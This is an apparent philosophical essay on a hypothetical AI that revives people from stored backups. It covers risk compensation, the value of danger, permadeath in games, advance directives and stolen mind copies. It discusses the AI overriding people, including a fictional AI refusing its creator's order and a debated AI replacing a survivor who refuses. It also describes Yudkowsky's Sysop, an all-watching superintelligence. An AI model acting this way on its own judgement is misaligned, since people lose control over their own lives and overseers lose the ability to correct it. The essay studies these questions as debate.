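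Backups could also make a population more reckless on average without changing anybody's behaviour, because people who take more risks would no longer die off. Suppose each climber in a group makes 100 climbs a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall on each climb. Without backups, about 10% of them die each year, and only about 14% are left after twenty years. With reliable backups, nearly all of them are still climbing. The AI would then see many more fatal falls among experienced climbers, and might wrongly conclude that backups had made each climber more careless.

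### How much more climbing would cancel the benefit?

If one climb in a thousand ends in a fatal fall, then by the residual risk formula, a climber with a backup who is certain of surviving could climb about 970 times as often before the expected loss of life reached its level without the backup.

The next table applies this to 1,000 people who each used to make ten climbs a year, so ten of them had a fatal fall in an average year. It shows what would happen if they all increased their climbing to the break-even point and each fatal fall involved two hours of severe pain.

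| Credence in survival | Climbs for each one made before | Fatal falls a year | Hours of severe pain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | about 10 | about 100 | about 200 |
| 99% | about 90 | about 900 | about 1,800 |
| 100% | about 970 | about 9,700 | about 19,400 |

At a credence of 50%, climbers could easily cancel the benefit by climbing twice as often. At full credence, each of them would have to make more than 26 climbs a day, far more than they would have time for, but they could still cancel the benefit by choosing more dangerous climbs. On a single climb with a 97% chance of a fatal fall, they would lose the same expected amount of life as on an ordinary climb without a backup.

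The break-even point is lower if pain counts as a loss to the climber. If the two hours of pain are as bad as losing 30 days of ordinary life, a climber with full credence can make about 370 climbs for each one made before, instead of 970. The pain hardly changes the figure for a climber with 50% credence, who still risks a much larger loss.

Climbers decide how much to climb based on what they believe about survival, but the number who die permanently depends on whether they are right. In the bottom row of the table, restoration fails after about ten of the 9,700 fatal falls each year. That is about as many permanent deaths as before backups if restoration is survival, but if it isn't, all 9,700 falls are permanent deaths. In the 50% row, the worst outcome is 20 permanent deaths. A population that is wrongly certain about restoration is therefore in far more danger than one that is unsure,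 and an AI that encourages certainty could be responsible for many deaths.

If restoration really is survival, though, backups can still benefit people even when extra risk-taking cancels the gain in years of life. A driver who uses a safer car to get home sooner gains time instead of safety, and a climber who makes more climbs gains more climbing. The proposal is meant to give people this choice. Risk compensation is a problem for it mainly when climbers misjudge what they are risking, or when other people suffer the consequences.

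### Costs that every extra death adds

A climber who believes they would survive through a backup may mind dying less, but that belief doesn't reduce the harm to anyone else. Each fatal fall still causes pain and leaves a body to recover and a family waiting for the climber to come back. If climbers with backups had ten times as many fatal falls, there would be ten times as much of this harm, even if every climber were restored.

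A partner who believes in restoration may suffer less each time, and might even get used to it. But a partner who thinks the climber died in the first fall and a stranger came home will not be comforted by the climber's confidence. If the climber falls every month, even a partner who is sure the same person returns will have to keep repeating conversations the climber has lost.

Rescue would also take work, even for a powerful AI, which would have to recover the body, restore the climber and perhaps build a new body each time. Nobody knows how much energy or equipment this would use. If each restoration used almost none, 9,700 a year among 1,000 people might not matter, but if each used a lot, people who never climbed would be giving up other things so that climbers could be restored.

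Falling climbers could also hit people below. Suppose one fatal fall in 200 hits someone. With ten fatal falls a year, that happens about once every twenty years, but with 9,700 it happens nearly once a week. Peltzman similarly concluded that safer cars had moved deaths from drivers to people outside the car. The walkers below might have backups too, but they did not agree to be hit, and some may not believe that restoration would save them.

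### Charging for revival, or rationing it

The mildest remedy would be to tell climbers what they have forgotten. Before each climb, the AI could offer to show them a recording of their last fall and tell them how long they were in pain. This would partly replace the memory lost in restoration. It would not stop anyone from climbing, and it would help most with people who had come to think of death as harmless. The AI could also make revival deliberately unpleasant, since the withdrawal caused by naloxone seems to make some opioid users careful, but it would then be hurting people for their own good.

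If a protective AI charged careful climbers less for backups, they would regain the reason to take care that free backups remove. In Spence and Zeckhauser's *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, insurance is meant to protect people from the full consequences of what nature does to them. That describes a climber hit by a sudden rockfall better than one who skipped an inspection to save an hour. Human insurers often can't tell these cases apart, but an AI that watched every climb could, and it could set its charges accordingly.

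Suppose each fatal fall burdens other people as much as 100 hours of work would. A fair charge for a climb with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall would be 1/1,000 of that, or six minutes of work. For a climb with a 1 in 10 chance, it would be ten hours. Most climbers would hardly notice a six-minute charge, but a ten-hour charge might make them look for a safer route.

The AI should collect the charge before the climb. If it waited until after a death, the restored climber would wake up owing 100 hours of work for a decision they might not remember making. If the restored climber is not the person who died, they would owe that work for a cliff they never climbed. Charging everyone in advance also spreads the work, so that a careful climber with bad luck does not have to do it all.

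A charge that only covers costs to other people is not paternalistic under Gerald Dworkin's definition, because the AI does not impose it for the climber's own good. It would become paternalistic if the AI raised it to 500 hours of work to keep people off the cliff for their own sake. A very high charge in money would be almost a ban for anyone who could not pay it, while rich climbers could go on as before. Charging hours of the climber's own work would be fairer, though it would still be harder on someone with children to look after.

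Rationing would make sense if the AI could restore only a limited number of people at a time. After an earthquake, it could reasonably restore the victims before people who had died on dangerous climbs, because otherwise the climbers' choices would delay everyone else. People would still be free to climb. Making climbers wait when there was no queue would be harder to justify, because they would not notice the delay and most of the punishment would fall on their families.

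The AI could instead limit how often people climb. If it kept everyone to their old ten climbs a year, there would still be ten fatal falls a year among the 1,000 climbers, provided they did not choose more dangerous routes. To prevent them from offsetting the limit with riskier climbs, it would have to cap each person's total risk, perhaps at a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal fall each year. It could justify this cap by the danger to walkers below and the cost of rescue. But a climber on an empty cliff, with no family and enough money to pay for restoration, could fairly ask why the cap applied to them. If the AI answered that they might be wrong about survival or were suffering too much, it would again be restricting people for their own good.

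Limiting the number of restorations would be even harder. Suppose the AI promised each person three and warned that a fourth death would be permanent. Naloxone's critics have not generally proposed so severe a limit, and even Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that it has "a clear and important role in harm-reduction". An AI that refused a fourth restoration would allow a permanent death it could easily prevent. If climbers expected it to give in, the warning would not make them more careful. The AI could close the cliff to anyone who had already died three times, but that would be an ordinary ban, imposed on the people who most wanted to climb.

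## Would dangerous activities keep their worth if nothing could be lost?

A climber with a backup still has to climb the same rock, and a mistake still ends in a fall. The revival proposal depends on the assumption that the climb is therefore worth as much as before. Some climbers would disagree, because part of what they value is that they could lose everything by making a mistake. If they are right, revival takes away some of what they wanted to be free to do.

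### What climbers get from danger

The philosopher J. S. Russell defended activities like climbing in "The Value of Dangerous Sport" (2005). He defines a dangerous sport as one that creates a significant risk of losing, or seriously impairing, some basic human capacity. He excludes thrills such as bungee jumping, which he classes as dangerous amusements. In a dangerous sport, people have to use their body, will, emotions and ingenuity together under physical threat. Russell argues that they discover and affirm who they are by pushing back limits that ordinary life doesn't test.

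Most of this would remain if climbers could be revived, because a backup doesn't make the climb any easier. The threat might not remain. In a passage that Big Think quotes, Russell says dangerous sport makes people face threats to "things that we cannot put a value on". A climber's life is one of those things, but a revived climber would lose only fifteen hours, and people routinely put a value on that much time. If Russell is right about why danger matters, a climb with a reliable backup offers less self-affirmation, though it is hard to say how much less.

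*Remote Sport* (Howe 2008) gives reasons to think that backups would take little away from the worth of dangerous sport. Howe argues that the main benefit of sport in wild places is self-knowledge, which risk can enhance but is not necessary for. Mountaineers want to get up a hard route and come home, and anyone who wanted only risk could drive a fast car blindfolded. A risky route is more satisfying partly because it is harder. It may demand more skill and endurance, or fear may make familiar moves difficult. A backup wouldn't change the skill a route demands, and it would reduce the difficulty that comes from fear only if it calmed the climber, which it might not.

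Other goods that Howe describes depend more on the stakes. Danger makes climbers shut out everything else and concentrate, and eventually it makes them ask what their priorities in life are. The prospect of pain is probably enough to make a climber with a backup concentrate, but that climber has much less reason to ask whether the route is worth dying for.

Self-reliance may suffer most. Howe quotes the philosopher Kevin Krein, who says that adventure athletes look for situations in which their survival depends on their own judgement and skill. The climber and writer Jon Krakauer found that the most rewarding parts of mountaineering came from "making critical decisions and dealing with the consequences". With a backup, the climber still makes the decisions, but the AI deals with most of the consequences. Howe notes that some people already object to mountain rescue services for this reason.

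Climbers compete to climb a route with less equipment than anyone before them, or to be first in some ever narrower category. Once most climbers had backups, "first ascent without a backup" would be an obvious new category. Some people would then give up their backups for their reputation, even if doing so didn't improve the climb, and others might feel pressure to follow.

Climbers may also overestimate how much the stakes mean to them. Howe cites Ruth Seifert's view that mountaineers accept risk only in the abstract, because they think terrible things don't happen to careful people like them. If so, a backup would hardly change how a climb feels, since the climber never expected to need it. The AI would also have a reason to question anyone who asked to climb without a backup, because they might not really believe they could die.

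### Can people be brave if they always come back?

In *The Therapy of Desire*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that human values as we know them depend on mortality. *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* (Fischer, 1999) quotes her description of courage as "a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of death". She similarly argues that moderation matters because excess can make people ill and eventually kill them, and that justice matters because people need food and other resources to live. If nobody could die, she thinks, human relationships would become more optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods, and people would pursue many activities less intensely because they could always do them again.

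Fischer replies that immortals could still show something very like courage when they risked terrible pain, disfigurement, separation from loved ones or financial ruin. He jokes that immortal philosophers would still find it hard to publish in a leading journal, even with endless time to write, and could suffer the new humiliation of having published only one paper there in all that time. Fischer doesn't think the question is settled, but he doubts that immortals' values would be unrecognisable to us.

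Fischer's reply works less well for people under a protective AI than for people who merely can't die. Restoration gives the climber an undamaged body, so disfigurement is no longer a danger, and separation from loved ones lasts about a day. The AI would presumably prevent financial ruin too, so pain is the only one of his examples that clearly remains.

Nussbaum's earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, allows for courage without a risk of death. In a passage that the Theopolis Institute quotes, she writes that courage requires the risk of death "or of serious damage". Two hours of agony at the foot of a cliff might count as serious damage. But she also mentions the risk of "becoming unable to risk", which suggests she had more lasting harm in mind, the kind that revival is designed to prevent.

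However, people with backups could still die, because the archive might fail or the restored person might be someone else. A climber who thinks there is a 50% chance of the latter needs plenty of courage to climb. Someone who is certain of coming back needs much less, so dangerous activities would require less of this kind of courage as the AI's guarantee became more convincing.

*And All Shall Be Changed*, a work of Christian ethics, argues that immortals would need courage even in paradise, to enjoy the full bodily presence of God. That may be true of paradise, but this kind of courage doesn't require danger, so it gives no one a reason to do something dangerous, such as climbing a cliff.

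Revival also reduces what people sacrifice when they die for others. Today, someone who dies saving a stranger from a fire gives up everything. With a backup, they would lose some hours and suffer pain, which is still generous, but less so. This change is hard to regret much, because the stranger would have a backup too, and nobody would keep fires burning just so firefighters could be brave. Climbing is different because climbers seek danger, and making it less serious may spoil what they came for.

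### What players say about permanent death

In most video games, a character who dies soon reappears. DayZ, a zombie survival game, is one of a few that make death permanent. A character who dies is lost along with everything the player has collected, which may represent weeks of play. In *Good Frustrations*, Allison, Carter and Gibbs report a 2014 survey that asked 1,704 DayZ players how enjoyable they found "the consequential nature of death". On a scale of one to five, 51% chose five and 26% chose four. Only 3% chose one, and most of those still described permanent death as an essential and positive feature.

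Players disliked dying, but they liked knowing that they could die, which made their hearts race and their decisions feel important. Some were so frustrated by a death that they stopped playing for weeks. Allison and colleagues suggest that fear leaves players in a state of high arousal, which turns into pleasure when they escape. They also cite Brendan Keogh, who played Minecraft under a rule of permanent death and retired without the character ever dying. Keogh felt that the rule had drastically changed the experience of the character's life, so stakes can add something even for people who never lose.

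Lasting losses may also change how players treat each other. In most shooting games, killing another player feels much like taking a chess piece. But *Guilt in DayZ*, by Carter and Allison, quotes a player who describes "a sick feeling in my stomach" after killing someone.

Skill and achievement don't seem to require permanent death. *Struggle as Flow* (2026) analysed players' reviews of three very difficult games, Sekiro, Dark Souls III and Elden Ring, in which characters die often and come back. Players mostly blamed themselves for these deaths, and one thought that 99% of them were their own fault. Some described a strong sense of mastery. But players could learn from each death because they remembered it. A climber restored from a backup made at midnight wouldn't remember that day's fall, and so couldn't learn from it in the same way.

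The comparison with real danger is weak because nobody playing DayZ dies. The player loses some hours or weeks of work but keeps every memory and can start again. This is closer to the restored climber's gap than to a permanent death. One DayZ player said the thought of losing four hours' worth of equipment made them very careful, paranoid and jumpy. If four hours can do that, the prospect of losing fifteen hours and being in pain might be thrilling enough for a climber. The survey may therefore show that people want to be able to lose something real, but not that the loss has to be final. However, a DayZ player feels the loss afterwards, and the restored climber may not.

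The survey also left out most people who dislike permanent death, since they had presumably stopped playing or never started. The respondents were 98.4% male, with an average age of 23. *Permalife Of The Archive* (2024) quotes the scholar Ruberg, who sees games where death is impossible as a rebuttal to the "masculinist" prestige of permanent death. A more varied group of players might have cared less about the stakes.

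### Breaking a promise not to revive

World of Warcraft Classic has "Hardcore" realms, where no spell can bring back a dead character. According to Shacknews' *World of Warcraft Classic developers explain Hardcore realms and permadeath*, the player can still move the character to an ordinary realm and carry on. Players treat these deaths as serious losses anyway. PC Gamer's *WoW Classic Hardcore squad clutches a world-first clear of Naxxramas* describes a team that won a very difficult battle after its leader's sacrifice. The survivors knelt by the leader's body and posed for pictures in tribute. The scene would have meant much less if the leader could have come back to life a minute later.

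On 23 March 2025, a network attack killed several characters belonging to OnlyFangs, a group of popular streamers, during a battle (Sportskeeda, 2025). Two days later, an associate production director at Blizzard, the game's developer, announced that the company would revive characters lost in such attacks. Stone's *In Response to the DDoS Attacks* said Blizzard might do the same after future mass deaths "at our sole discretion". The company would still not revive characters killed by ordinary disconnections, delays or bugs.

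Many players replied that this was a fair exception. Others were angry, and one of the most popular replies was a complaint that death was now permanent "unless you are a streamer". Mein-MMO's *Blizzard changes rule for WoW Classic Hardcore* (2025) reported that OnlyFangs planned one last outing, after which several players would leave its regular schedule. They may have had other reasons to leave, so this doesn't show that revival spoiled the game for them.

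DayZ players made a similar distinction between fair and unfair deaths. They resented being killed by a bug or by a distant sniper they never saw, since they could learn nothing from it. *Fear, loss and meaningful play* also argues that permanent death is a good experience for players only when it is meaningful. Likewise, a climber might want a fall to be final but still want the AI to revive them after a murder or an earthquake.

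The AI could offer this by promising not to use the climber's backup after a fall. But the climber would know that the AI could change its mind, as Blizzard did, and a protective AI would have a much stronger motive to do so than a games company. Only deleting the backup would fully convince the climber that a fall would be final.

### Are people happier with choices they can't undo?

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether people like what they have chosen more when they can't change their minds. They taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap prints over the next few days, and others could not. Students who could not swap came to like the print they kept more than students who could. Only one student asked for a swap, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. Other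 students, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second experiment participants picked one of two art posters before learning whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, people with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 places higher among nine posters than they had before. People who could exchange theirs hardly changed their ranking. Both experiments were small, with 25 people in the main photograph comparison and 29 in the poster one. In a third study, Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to people, and most preferred to be in the group that could exchange.

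Later work mostly agrees. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) concludes that reversible decisions leave people less satisfied and more regretful. *Keeping one's options open* reports an experiment in which a reversible choice took up some of people's working memory, which partly explained their regret. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three more studies of why the effect occurs. However, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the original experiments with methods and analyses fixed in advance. Preferences also vary. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, Shiner found that some people who always search for the best option would rather make final decisions, because deciding makes them anxious.

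These experiments don't fit the climb very well. A backup doesn't let climbers take back the decision to climb, and those who never fall have nothing to undo. The experiments are more relevant to the decision whether to have a backup. Someone who has given up their backup but can ask for a new one every morning might keep wondering whether to do so, and might be more content if they gave it up for a whole year.

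The results also show that people may prefer an option that will make them less satisfied. Even if nearly everyone accepted a backup, the AI could not conclude that they all still enjoyed climbing as much. But liking a poster slightly less matters very little compared with dying permanently, so the AI would need far better evidence than this before it encouraged anyone to give up a backup.

### Disposables and death contracts

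In Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, some citizens of the Culture do extreme sports without any backup. According to the Culture Wiki, they call themselves Disposables and are proud of the name, although it could be an insult if others had imposed it. About half of the people in one wing-flying session are Disposables and the rest have backups, so the sport appeals to both groups. The Culture lets each person choose whether to have a backup.

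Hubble, in *Bricoleurs in SF*, asks why people leave fictional utopias to look for danger. Those with backups might be bored tourists on something like a gap year, or they might be making a point about self-determination. Disposables, who have no backups, are harder to dismiss as tourists because they can lose everything. But their pride in the name suggests that status is part of the attraction, as it might be for climbers without backups.

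In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, nobody has the Disposables' choice, because the AI must not let anyone die permanently. It allows death contracts, under which it does not intervene until a person dies and then restores them. Some people use them to seek out ever more extreme deaths. Williams writes that the heroine, Caroline, has anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning".

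Howe suggests that people might go to such extremes because, as they get used to one level of danger, they need more of it to feel the same accomplishment. A climber can look for a harder route, but for someone whose deaths are never final, adding pain may be the easiest way to raise the stakes.

These are only novels, but they raise a possibility the AI should consider. If it insisted that everyone have a backup, some people might look for intensity in suffering instead, and revival cannot undo suffering. For someone like that, a single climb without a backup might be less harmful than a hundred agonising deaths with one.

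### Asking to climb without a backup

Some people refuse backups because they don't believe restoration is survival. A climber may believe that it is, and refuse a backup because it would remove the real stakes they want from the climb. The AI could delete this climber's backup at the foot of the cliff and make a new one at the top, so that only the climb carried the additional risk.

The AI could also let climbers choose how much to lose. Before a climb, someone might ask it to delete all their backups from the past month or year, so that after a fatal fall it would have to restore them from an older one. The table shows the expected loss for a climber who has 50 years left to live and is certain that the restored person would be them. As before, one climb in a thousand ends in a painless but fatal fall, and restoration works 99.9% of the time.

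| What the climber would lose in a fatal fall | Expected loss per climb |
|---|---|
| Fifteen hours | about 27 minutes |
| One month | about 70 minutes |
| One year | about 9 hours |
| Ten years | about 3.7 days |
| The rest of their life | about 18 days |

If DayZ players are any guide, many climbers might find that the risk of losing a month was enough. Losing ten years would be a much more serious stake, but it would also hurt the climber's family. Some people would still say that only the risk of permanent death is enough.

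The AI might refuse to let climbers go without a backup because climbing with one is nearly as good. They could climb the same rock with the same skill and still risk pain and the loss of a year. Howe's argument that risk is not necessary supports this reasoning. For climbers who mainly enjoy the movement or the view, a compulsory backup would be like Gerald Dworkin's seat belt, which hardly affects the drive.

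But the AI may be wrong about what is nearly as good. Early in Williams's novel, a gunman attacks Lawrence, the AI's creator, in a television studio. Lawrence is afraid but believes in his work enough to be willing to go back on stage. The AI, Prime Intellect, refuses to appear if he does, even when he says he will order it to, so he has to speak to audiences through a camera in a safe room. Viewers lose very little because they can still see and hear him, but Lawrence loses the chance to stand by his work in person, which was why he was willing to take the risk.

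If a close substitute were enough to justify a ban, the AI could also require every climber to use a rope. Climbing with a rope is very similar to climbing without one, and on Howe's account it offers most of the same benefits. Even people with backups would then not be free to climb without a rope, which the revival proposal was meant to allow.

The AI could answer that it insists on the safer version only when the loss would be permanent. This is consistent, but it makes permanent loss the main reason for the ban. The expected loss for people without backups is the same as before backups existed, so a hard paternalist has as much reason as ever to keep them off the cliff. But a ban now takes less from them, because they can still climb with a backup. Some would find that a small sacrifice, but for someone who cares mainly about the stakes, climbing with a backup might be almost as bad as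 not climbing at all. The AI would again have to choose between that person's safety and their liberty.

The number of permanent deaths the AI would have to accept depends on how many people ask to go without backups. Suppose 1,000 climbers each make ten climbs a year, and one climb in 1,000 is fatal. If one in a hundred climbers gives up backups while climbing, there will be about one permanent death every ten years. If half of them do, as among Banks's wing-flyers, there will be about five a year. The AI could keep the number down without forbidding anything by refusing to confirm who had climbed without a backup. People could still choose to risk permanent death, but those who mainly wanted the reputation would find it harder to prove they had earned it.

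## What would a protective AI still have to forbid?

Even with perfect revival, a protective AI would have to stop people from doing many things to others without their consent. Climbers can decide to risk their own lives, for example, but they can't make that decision for the walkers below. The AI would also have to forbid some new things, such as stealing or abusing a stored mind.

### Killing someone who will come back

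Suppose a man pushes the climber off the cliff, knowing that the AI made a backup at midnight. The climber comes home the next day. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel asks whether it would be murder to kill someone like Shriya, and whether it matters if her backup is ten days or ten years old. Banks defines murder as irretrievable brain-death, and by that definition neither killing would be murder.

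If the biological view or the narrow psychological view is right, the push is murder. The climber is dead, and restoring a similar person from the backup doesn't undo that. If the restored person is the climber, the push is closer to a very serious assault that also permanently erases fifteen hours of the climber's experience. If the backup were ten years old, that loss would be much worse than the assault.

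The killer can't know which of these he has done. On the earlier figures, the victim's expected loss is about 19 days if restoration is certain to be survival, about five years at 90% credence, and about 25 years at 50%. Climbers may risk their own lives on their theory of survival, but the killer has no right to risk someone else's life on his. A killer who believes restoration is survival is like someone who fires a gun into a house he believes is empty. If he thinks restoration is death and pushes the victim anyway, he intends murder, even if restoration turns out to be survival.

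The AI can prevent the crime without classifying it, and preventing it is not paternalistic. Two people with backups who freely agree to fight to the death with swords are more like the climber. The AI would only have to make sure that neither had agreed out of fear or to pay off a debt.

Accidents are harder, because almost everything people do puts someone else in a little danger. In the earlier example, a falling climber hits a walker about once in 200,000 climbs. Societies already accept small risks like this from drivers. Even when the walkers have backups, the AI should judge the danger as if they had none, unless they have told it otherwise, because some of them will think that a person who is restored has still died. It could also close the path during a climb, or catch a falling climber just before they hit someone. It could make that catch even if the climber had asked it to keep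 its drones away, because that would protect the walker.

### Harms that death would end

Guaranteed revival takes effect when someone dies, so it doesn't help a kidnapping victim who is kept alive. Backups might even make captivity longer. If the victim dies, the AI will restore them from the night before the kidnapping, out of the kidnapper's reach, so a kidnapper who wants to keep hold of a victim has to keep them alive. The AI could restore the victim without waiting for them to die, which would give their family someone back, but the original person would still be captive. The AI therefore has to find and free captives directly, as the police do now.

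Stealing a backup could do more harm than kidnapping someone. A thief who ran the climber's backup on a computer would create a person who remembers going to bed the night before and wakes up under the thief's control. The thief could torture that person to death and start again, or run a thousand copies at once, and the climber might never find out. If programs can't be conscious, none of this would hurt anyone, but few people would want to rely on that.

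Suppose a thief ran 1,000 copies of someone and abused each for a year. If a year of abuse is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, the theft would do as much harm as the loss of 1,000 years of life. For a climber who makes ten climbs a year and is certain of surviving through restoration, a backup saves about half a year of expected life annually. The backup is therefore worth having only if the yearly chance of such a theft is below 1 in 2,000. Someone who never climbs and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year gains much less from a backup, so the chance of theft would have to be below 1 in 20,000. If the thief ran a million copies, both limits would be a thousand times lower. The AI has to count the copies' suffering even if the climber thinks of them as strangers and doesn't care.

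Engineers could try to lock the records so that no computer would run a mind from an earlier point in its life. This would stop the thief, but it would also prevent the AI from restoring anyone, because restoration means running a person from an earlier point. The lock would need an exception for people who have really died, and whoever certified the deaths would then be able to unlock the records.

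### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considered what it would take to prevent this kind of abuse everywhere. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises, and he doubted that such a world would stay peaceful. If the polises had unbreakable defences, the rulers of one could create and torture trillions of people, and nobody outside could stop them. He called this the "hell polis" problem. If some polises could not defend themselves, they would be at risk of attack, because a large enough group of independent superintelligences would eventually include an aggressor.

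Yudkowsky's solution was the Sysop, a single superintelligence that would act as the solar system's operating system. Communities might still have their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another mind. People who disliked interference might hardly notice it. They could do whatever they wanted with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but his point was that a system can be all-powerful without meddling.

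The revival proposal needs a similar rule. Yudkowsky's brief summary of friendly behaviour includes eliminating involuntary pain and death, but the climber accepted the danger voluntarily. A Sysop would presumably let the climber fall but stop the thief from running the climber's backup.

The rule would be harder to apply to someone who abuses a copy of themselves. Suppose the climber runs last night's backup in a painful simulation to find out which holds are loose, and says that people may do what they like with their own minds. The copy remembers agreeing to this at bedtime. But once it is running, there are two people, and only the copy is in pain. Even if both have an equal claim to be the climber, as Cerullo thinks, the AI should end the simulation as soon as the copy asks it to.

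To enforce the rule, the AI would have to inspect every machine powerful enough to run a mind. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep watch unobtrusively even on an Earth set aside for people who wanted to stay biological, partly to stop anyone there from creating an AI on a home computer and tormenting it. The AI would also have to recognise which programs contain minds. *Nonperson Predicates* suggests that a powerful enough system trying to predict a human accurately would probably build a model that thinks it is that human. A program written only to predict what the climber would do next might therefore contain a mind that could be harmed.

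Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as his personal opinion about what a friendly AI would probably choose. His case for letting one system gather so much power depended on the assumption that only humans can be corrupted by power. If no single entity could be trusted with that much, he thought a friendly AI would favour several independent civilisations. He soon revised, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the part of the theory about what such an AI should try to do.

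### When the climber survives as someone else

Suppose the climber survives a fall with a serious head injury. A few months later they can speak and reason normally, but they used to be driven and solitary and are now placid and sociable. They are happy and have no interest in climbing. Before the climb, they had signed an instruction for the AI to replace them with their latest backup if an injury ever permanently changed their character. The AI offers to carry it out, and the survivor refuses.

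Doctors and families face a similar problem with dementia. Matilda Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022) retells the story of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, used to visit. Margo painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she then caught an illness doctors could easily cure. Should the doctors let her die?

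Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that people's earlier decisions should remain binding after they develop severe dementia, a principle he calls precedent autonomy. He rejects the popular idea that we should respect people's choices because they know their own interests best. We also respect the choices of people who smoke although they wish they didn't, and of people who refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own character and values. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do that, so their present wishes don't have the same authority as the decisions they made while they still could.

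Dworkin tested his view on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If the man loses his nerve when he is about to die and begs for blood, Dworkin would give it to him, because a competent person has changed his mind. If an accident has left the man deranged when he begs, Dworkin would refuse. Dworkin accepted the harsh implication that doctors would violate a demented patient's autonomy by saving them, even if the patient was pleading to live. But he allowed that doctors might be unable to refuse such a plea, or might have other good reasons to grant it.

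The law professor Rebecca Dresser, his best-known critic, argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One reason she gives is that healthy people don't know what it would be like to live with dementia. In the transcript of *Session 6* (2004) of the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, she describes a study in which dialysis patients wrote instructions for their own care in case they developed severe dementia. When researchers asked how strictly doctors should follow these instructions, a third of the patients said strictly, a third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and a third wanted them to ignore the instructions completely. Dresser added that people's preferences often change without their noticing, so they may never update their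 instructions.

Dworkin's reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, relies on two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern having pleasant experiences, and they end when the person stops enjoying the thing. Critical interests concern what one values becoming a reality, and they can outlast the person's awareness of them. For example, it makes sense to look after a dead sailor's boat for his sake. Dworkin thought Margo still had a critical interest in avoiding life with dementia, even though she no longer thought about it.

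### Applying the dispute to the climber

The injured climber can still reason and make plans, so on most readings of Dworkin the refusal is a competent change of mind and cancels the earlier instruction. However, Dworkin also suggested that people may lose their right to decide if their new choices are "radically discontinuous" with their earlier values. This would let the AI replace the survivor, but it would also apply to a religious convert. Dworkin only said "perhaps", and it seems better to drop the suggestion than to let an AI erase a competent adult for having changed too much.

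Now suppose the injury was worse. The survivor can't follow a conversation for long or manage money, but they like music and visitors, and get upset when anyone mentions the backup. Dworkin would follow the instruction and Dresser probably would not. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks a patient's present interests should prevail as long as the patient can still value things, even if they need help acting on those values. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that if the change is so drastic that the patient is a new individual, and that individual is still a person, the earlier one has no more right to run their life than a stranger has.

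A backup could make the climber's injury reversible, unlike Margo's dementia. Carter argues that doctors should treat Margo because her contentment is a settled part of who she now is. They need not ask what she would want without dementia, because she will always have it. Carter views the deranged Witness differently, because the Witness will recover and be appalled. The climber's case is therefore more like the Witness's. If the AI rebuilt the damaged parts of the brain from the midnight record, someone with the old character would wake up and thank it. But that gratitude proves very little, because the AI would have put back the values that approve of the operation, and the survivor would also be grateful if left alone.

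The AI could also try to settle the matter by running the midnight backup and asking it, but that would create a second climber, whom the AI would then have to look after or end. The answer would also be predictable, because the backup is the person who signed the instruction and would know no more about the survivor's life than they did then.

The AI could partly satisfy both sides by restoring the climber from the backup and leaving the survivor alone. Nobody would have to die, and someone with the old values would carry on the old life. But the two would have to divide a home, savings and perhaps a marriage. An earlier self who could not bear the thought of living on as someone else would not be satisfied, because the survivor would still be there. And on the biological view, only the survivor is really the climber.

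A general policy would still have drawbacks. If the AI replaces injured people only when they ask, it will never replace those who are content, however much they once dreaded ending up that way. Others may ask for bad reasons. A violent husband could press his wife to be restored from a backup made before he first hit her, and she would then not remember why she should leave.

If the AI follows earlier instructions instead, it may have to kill a happy person who is begging it not to. The instructions would also be hard to write, because a condition such as "if my character changes for good" could cover a stroke, a bereavement or falling in love. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, warns that healthy people may undervalue life with an illness or disability they have never had. Most people would write their instructions while healthy.

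A compromise would be to let earlier instructions bind people only while they are temporarily confused. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. The AI could likewise ignore a refusal from someone who was drunk or delirious, but accept it if they still refused after a month of clear thinking. For survivors who never think clearly again, Dresser's argument is stronger. If the AI wrongly leaves a contented person alive, it can still use the backup a year later, but if it wrongly replaces them, it can't bring them back.

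### What the AI would have to watch

To keep its promise to revive people, the AI has to scan them often, store the scans, notice when anyone dies, and make sure that nobody else runs a copy. It has to know whether each person is alive, wherever they are, whereas an AI that protected climbers by closing cliffs would mainly need to watch the cliffs.

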